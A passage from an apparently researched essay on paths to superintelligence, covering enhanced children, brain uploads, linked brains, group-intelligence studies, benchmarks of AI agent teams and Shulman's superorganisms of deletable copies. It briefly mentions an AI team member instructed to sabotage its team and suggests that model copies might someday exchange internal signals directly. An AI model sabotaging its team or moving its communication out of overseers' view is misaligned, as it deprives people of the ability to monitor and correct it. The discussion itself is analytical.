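Pearce doesn't expect digital computers to become superintelligent before enhanced people do. He thinks computers will never be conscious, and that a complete superintelligence would have to understand minds and feelings through its own experience. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence depends only on how well a mind performs, so a machine could meet it even if Pearce were right about consciousness.

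The main objection is generation time. If each round of embryo editing added 15 points, and the enhanced children planned the next round at 25, a century would allow four rounds and a gain of 60 points. Cleverer researchers would plan each round faster, but children would still take many years to grow up, so the generation time can't fall far enough to meet Ord's condition for a runaway.

Pearce's argument would be much stronger if adults could edit themselves, because a round might then take a few years. His second step could also speed things up, since software can improve while the children are growing. But the software would then improve faster than the people it was supposed to help, and would probably overtake them.

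An upload that ran a thousand times as fast as a biological brain could go through the equivalent of a 20-year education in about a week. It could also test changes on copies of itself, as den Otter had planned. By the lower of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, running at that speed would take about a million H100 chips, even if the work could be divided among them without delays. A small team would need a very large company's data centres, or much more efficient chips.

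An uploaded person could be sped up and copied almost immediately, but making them smarter is a separate problem. An upload would begin as a complicated network that nobody designed or fully understands, so Yudkowsky's argument that an AI can rewrite the machinery it thinks with applies less well to an upload than to software that people wrote. Still, a researcher who could try a thousand changes a day on uploads would be far more likely to find useful ones than any doctor working on living patients.

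Uploading is the only one of these routes by which the people in a small team might plausibly become superintelligent in weeks, but it also needs the most work by others beforehand. Much of that work involves using AI to trace neurons and model their behaviour. By the time AI can do this for a whole human brain, somebody may well have already built a superintelligent machine.

### Enhancing a few people first

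Yudkowsky no longer expects human researchers to solve the alignment problem in time. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggest stopping AI development and making a small number of people much smarter so that they can solve it. Long before that, MIRI said in *New Paper*, its announcement of Shulman and Bostrom's article, that iterated embryo selection had "significant strategic relevance" for building a friendly AI.

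One attraction of the proposal is that it needs only one large gain, not an intelligence explosion. Another is that it starts with people, whose motives we understand better than those of a new kind of machine, though den Otter would have said that this changes once people are powerful enough.

Critics object mainly to the timing. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in 2052, and today's methods would make that child only a few IQ points smarter than a sibling. In 2025, Byrnes forecast that brain-like AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, which means by 2050 at the latest, and many people expect superintelligence much sooner. Supporters can reply that enhancing adults would be quicker, but this is the part of genetics with the least evidence behind it.

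The plan therefore depends on a halt that lasts for decades, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, because the children would otherwise arrive too late. During such a halt, a generation is an acceptable wait, and research on safer methods of enhancement could continue.

The children might also choose not to work on safety. A person clever enough to solve alignment would be equally useful to a company trying to build superintelligence first, and could probably earn more there. Parents and governments could encourage the children to work on safety but could hardly force them to.

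## Whether many minds can work as one

A team might also become superintelligent by joining its members into a group mind, without making any one of them much smarter. Den Otter mentioned this only as a compromise that might keep his uploads from fighting. Others have treated it as a separate route to superintelligence, though they disagree about how closely the members would need to be connected.

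Vinge had the loosest version of this idea. By 2012 he thought that computer networks and their users were the most obviously successful of his routes to superintelligence, and he called these combinations group minds, whether they had two members or seven billion. He argued that with enough real-time computer support, the general public would become the most powerful intellectual player of 2013 to 2019. He admired Wikipedia, but he also worried about misinformation, hijacking, and nationalist group minds that might take their governments' policies further than intended. His worries have held up better than his forecast. Together, Wikipedia's volunteers know far more than any one person, but they would fail Bostrom's test for an intellect because nobody can hold a conversation with all of them.

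Sandberg's *We, Borg* considered borganisms, in which minds are connected much more closely. It called them an "easy" way to create superhuman entities and saw no obvious barrier to building them. But in January 1999 Sandberg told the Extropians list that he found it ironic that people proposed borganisms so often, because they looked harder to build than enhanced individuals. Human minds evolved to be separate, so he thought extending one would probably be easier than connecting several in a useful way.

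In a reply to Sandberg, another list member asked readers to imagine reptile minds dreading a future in which a mammal's cortex would dominate them. We have both layers and are glad of the newer one. That is a good argument that joining a larger mind could be worth it, but it doesn't make joining two adults' brains any easier, because they didn't evolve together over millions of years as the layers of our brains did.

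### Connecting brains

Sandberg estimated that speech and body language carry 10 to 100 bits per second. The two halves of a brain, which normally behave as one mind, can exchange up to about 10¹⁰ bits per second through the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres between them. He thought a true group mind would probably need about that much bandwidth, at least a hundred million times what speech and body language carry. But he thought much less might be enough, since conscious thought seems to handle only about 100 bits per second.

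*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives an example of what people might gain by joining their minds. Suppose an idea in physics would solve a problem in economics, but only someone who knows both fields deeply would notice. An economist and a physicist could talk for years without finding it, because neither knows what to ask. If each could use the other's knowledge directly, they might see the connection at once.

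The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, has 200–250 million fibres. Sotala and Valpola guessed that joining two brains would take at least millions of connections, and described the rest as a matter of scaling up existing technology. But the 2006 brain implant they cited had 96 electrodes, and Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, had 1,024. At that rate of growth, implants would reach a million electrodes in the 2070s.

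Even with enough connections, the brains would need to learn to understand each other. Signals between parts of the cortex have no fixed meaning, so the receiving part learns from experience what each signal predicts. Sotala and Valpola also expected a direct link to produce a single mind with a single focus of attention, the reverse of what happens when surgeons cut the corpus callosum. The joined pair would know more but could think about only one thing at a time.

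They therefore preferred to use an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that learns by the same rules as the cortex:

1. A person and their exocortex learn to interpret each other's signals, probably over months or years.
2. The exocortex also learns a standard code, much as a person learns a language.
3. Two people whose exocortices use the same code can then connect without starting again.
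4. If the exocortex can keep several trains of thought apart, the people can share memories while each thinks about something different.

This plan assumes that the cortex uses roughly one learning method throughout, as Byrnes also believes. Sotala and Valpola supported this with experiments in which surgeons routed signals from young animals' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, which learned to represent what the animals saw. These experiments are good evidence that the cortex can adapt to unfamiliar input, but weaker evidence that an adult could share a stranger's understanding of economics.

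Researchers have linked brains directly, but only to send very simple messages. In 2013 Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues recorded one rat's brain activity as it chose between two levers, and used the recording to stimulate a second rat's brain. The second rat chose the matching lever in nearly two-thirds of trials, compared with half expected by chance. In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from a person in India to people in France. The sender imagined moving his hands or feet to signal ones and zeros, and magnetic pulses either made the receivers see a flash or did not. Each bit took about half a minute to send.

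In 2019, Linxing Jiang and colleagues had five groups of three people play a game like *Tetris* with their brains connected. Two members could see the whole screen, and each sent a yes or no to a third, who had to decide whether to turn a block without seeing where it would land. The groups chose correctly about 81% of the time, and the receivers learned to rely more on the better sender. However, a sender could have given the same answer aloud in a second. These experiments show that a brain can learn to use a signal from another brain, but none of them let two people combine what they knew.

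Uploads could be connected without surgery, since linking a neuron in one upload to a neuron in another would be a change to software. But nobody has mapped a whole human brain, and uploads of two people would still have to learn to understand each other's signals.

### The cost of keeping everyone informed

Connections also take time to use. If everyone in a group mind communicates with everyone else, the total traffic grows as the square of the number of members. Sandberg pointed out that if this takes attention away from work, the group must have a best size, beyond which new members reduce the total work done.

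Suppose each member spends 1% of its time keeping up with each of the others. Ten members then do the work of 9.1, fifty do the work of 25.5, and a hundred do the work of one, because each spends 99% of its time keeping up with the rest.

A better arrangement can raise this limit a great deal. Sandberg suggested a hypercube, in which each of N members communicates with only log₂ N others. With 1,024 members, each would have ten contacts, and a message could reach anyone in at most ten steps. At the same 1% per contact, they would do the work of about 920, if passing on messages took no extra effort. He also suggested dividing problems among small temporary groups, with some system to organise the groups, but that works only if the problem can be divided.

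### How well people think in groups

Human groups are the closest thing to group minds that psychologists can test. In two studies, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others. A single statistical factor, which Woolley and colleagues called c, explained 43% of the variation in group performance in one study and 44% in the other. General intelligence typically explains 30–50% of the variation in individual performance.

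Surprisingly, c correlated only weakly with the members' own intelligence, at 0.15 with their average score and 0.19 with the highest. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

Woolley's team and its collaborators have repeated the main result several times, including with groups that worked online, but other researchers have found less support for it. In the first study, c correlated at 0.52 with how well groups played checkers against a computer. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, combined eight independent samples totalling 857 groups and found an average correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a further task. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested a small sample of 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better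 than one. They also cite work by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* cites research suggesting that many people score near the maximum on the eyes test, so the test may be poor at telling them apart.

Even if c exists, it would matter less for superintelligence than its name suggests. It describes how groups differ from one another, and a group with a high c can still do worse than its cleverest member would alone. Sandberg summarized the psychology as showing that groups often beat individuals on problems they can divide, but do no better than their most gifted member on simple problems they can't divide.

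### One AI agent against a team

AI agents allow a much cleaner test, because researchers can give one agent and a team the same tools and amount of computing. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In the other three, they debated, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The table shows average success rates for the single agent and the best kind of team, and how much better or worse the best and worst kinds did than the single agent.

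| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 57% | 35% | −39% | −70% |

Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. The small differences in the command-line and software rows mean little, because each model attempted only 20 problems of each kind.

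The agents' records suggest why teams' results differed so much between finance and *Minecraft*. When a team assesses a merger, one agent can read news about regulation while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. To make a stone wall in *Minecraft*, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the stock check to another, though every agent could already see the stock, so only the third agent did anything useful. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

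Bigger teams spent more of their effort talking. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 to the number of turns n agents needed. It predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent needed about seven. The average budget of 4,800 tokens allows about 670 tokens per turn for a single agent and about 30, roughly a sentence, for a team of ten. The formula comes mostly from teams of three or four, so the figures for ten are extrapolations.

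Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect losses. Let C be everything a single agent can see, M the messages that a team makes from it, and Y the right answer. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises.

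Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 1,000 tokens for thinking, a single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, while the five kinds of team answered between 33.3% and 38.8% correctly. With 10,000 tokens, the best kind of team almost matched the single agent, scoring 42.3% against 42.6%. When the researchers replaced 70% of the text the single agent read with random words, a team that worked in steps did better.

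The theorem assumes that one agent can see everything and use it well. A society doesn't meet that condition, because its members know different things and nobody could read everything they know. Some problems are too long even for a single AI agent, and *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) cites studies in which teams did better by dividing them up. So the theorem counts against splitting a small problem among identical agents, but not much against Sandberg's car factory.

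Teams whose members do know different things can also fail to defer to the member who knows best. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let four AI models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member. Telling them who the expert was helped only a little, because they kept seeking a compromise between the expert and everyone else. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once they know who it is. Larger AI teams did worse. Because the teams compromised, however, a member instructed to sabotage them did little harm.

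These are mostly models from 2025, and better ones may cooperate better. The tests also leave out speed, the main reason to use a team. A single agent writes one token after another, and adding chips can speed it up only so far. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would have needed nearly two years to write what Anthropic's agents wrote in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI company with plenty of chips and a deadline would therefore choose a team even if each agent became somewhat less efficient.

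### Copies that share a goal

The members of a group mind may also want different things. Sandberg worried about selfish members who would profit at the group's expense, and suggested using the network to track what everyone did. Sotala and Valpola hoped that merging would bring people's goals together, but admitted it might reveal a conflict instead. Two communists might merge to promote communism, then discover that one was a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could create a flawed mind and send it to join the group.

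Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed starting with copies of one upload. His superorganism is a group of related uploads, each willing to be deleted for the sake of their shared aims:

1. Its makers test one upload thoroughly, using staged situations and direct inspection of its software, until they know where its loyalties lie.
2. They save it in that state, preferably when it is rested and working at its best.
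3. They start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards.
4. No copy lives long enough for its experiences to change its values.
5. Any number of copies can therefore trust each other without contracts or courts.

Shulman thought this could make uploads several times as productive, since every copy would work at its peak. The group could also try new teaching methods or changes to the brain on thousands of copies, and keep only the copies that improved. Uploads that refused to be deleted would have trouble competing.

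Whether anyone would agree to this depends partly on what they think death is. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers whether a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy. More than a third leaned towards saying the person survives, and slightly fewer towards saying the person dies. Someone in the first group might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see it as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

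In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson thought Shulman was relying on the intuition that a mind's values fit into a small file, which could easily be copied into every part of a large system. As far as anyone knows, a human brain has no such file. Its values are probably spread through the same connections as its memories, so a copy of a brain that learned a great deal might change its values too. Deleting the copy prevents this but also discards what it learned, unless somebody can save the knowledge without the change in values.

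Copying also changes the risk of betrayal in a group like den Otter's. If 1,000 copies in the same situation always make the same choice, and each has a 1% chance of trying to cheat, the chance that any of them tries is also 1%, but if one does, they all do. Copying a person therefore reduces the danger the copies pose to one another while increasing the danger that person poses to everyone else.

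Shulman saw that danger. He imagined two countries, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by losing 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would find that loss terrible, but a superorganism would see it as routine deletion because it could soon replace the copies. But he thought superorganisms could also keep treaties that humans can't. Each side would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and regularly return them to their saved state so that they couldn't bring home secrets. Den Otter's members could have used such inspectors if they already had uploads.

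### One mind or many

AI companies already run something like a superorganism. They start many copies of a model from the same saved state, give each copy a task, and discard its working memory when the task is over. The copies have the same training, so they are much more likely to share goals than a group of people, though different instructions can still put them in conflict. They mostly communicate in text, which carries far less information than the signals inside each model. Kim and colleagues suggest that models might one day exchange those signals directly. Copies would have an advantage over human brains in doing this, because a signal would initially mean roughly the same thing in each copy.

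A team of copies works like many minds when it communicates, because it loses information in every message and can waste most of its effort on coordination. But it is close to one mind in its goals, since its members have little reason to bargain or compete. The boundary between one mind and many is less clear than it seems even for a single model. Evans and colleagues found something like a debate inside reasoning models.

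Whether many minds count as one has practical consequences. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, Sebo asks how connected minds would challenge our individualistic ideas of what we owe each other. For example, if every copy of an upload counted as a person with a vote, anyone who could afford a billion copies could outvote most countries. But counting all the copies as one person would give a single vote to a billion beings that might each be able to suffer.

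A team of copies could plausibly become what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence by doing an enormous amount of divisible work very quickly. There is much less evidence that the team could have ideas that its best member could not, and experiments with AI teams mostly suggest otherwise. To have such ideas, the team would probably have to use its many members to build a better mind.

On Clemmensen's 1998 grid, a million copies of one model would supply as many workers as a swell, but they would serve the goals of one mind or one company. Someone worried about who controls the result could therefore count them as one. The copies would also lack the variety that Sandberg and Hall thought a community needs, so a person who expects progress to require many different minds shouldn't count them as a million contributors.
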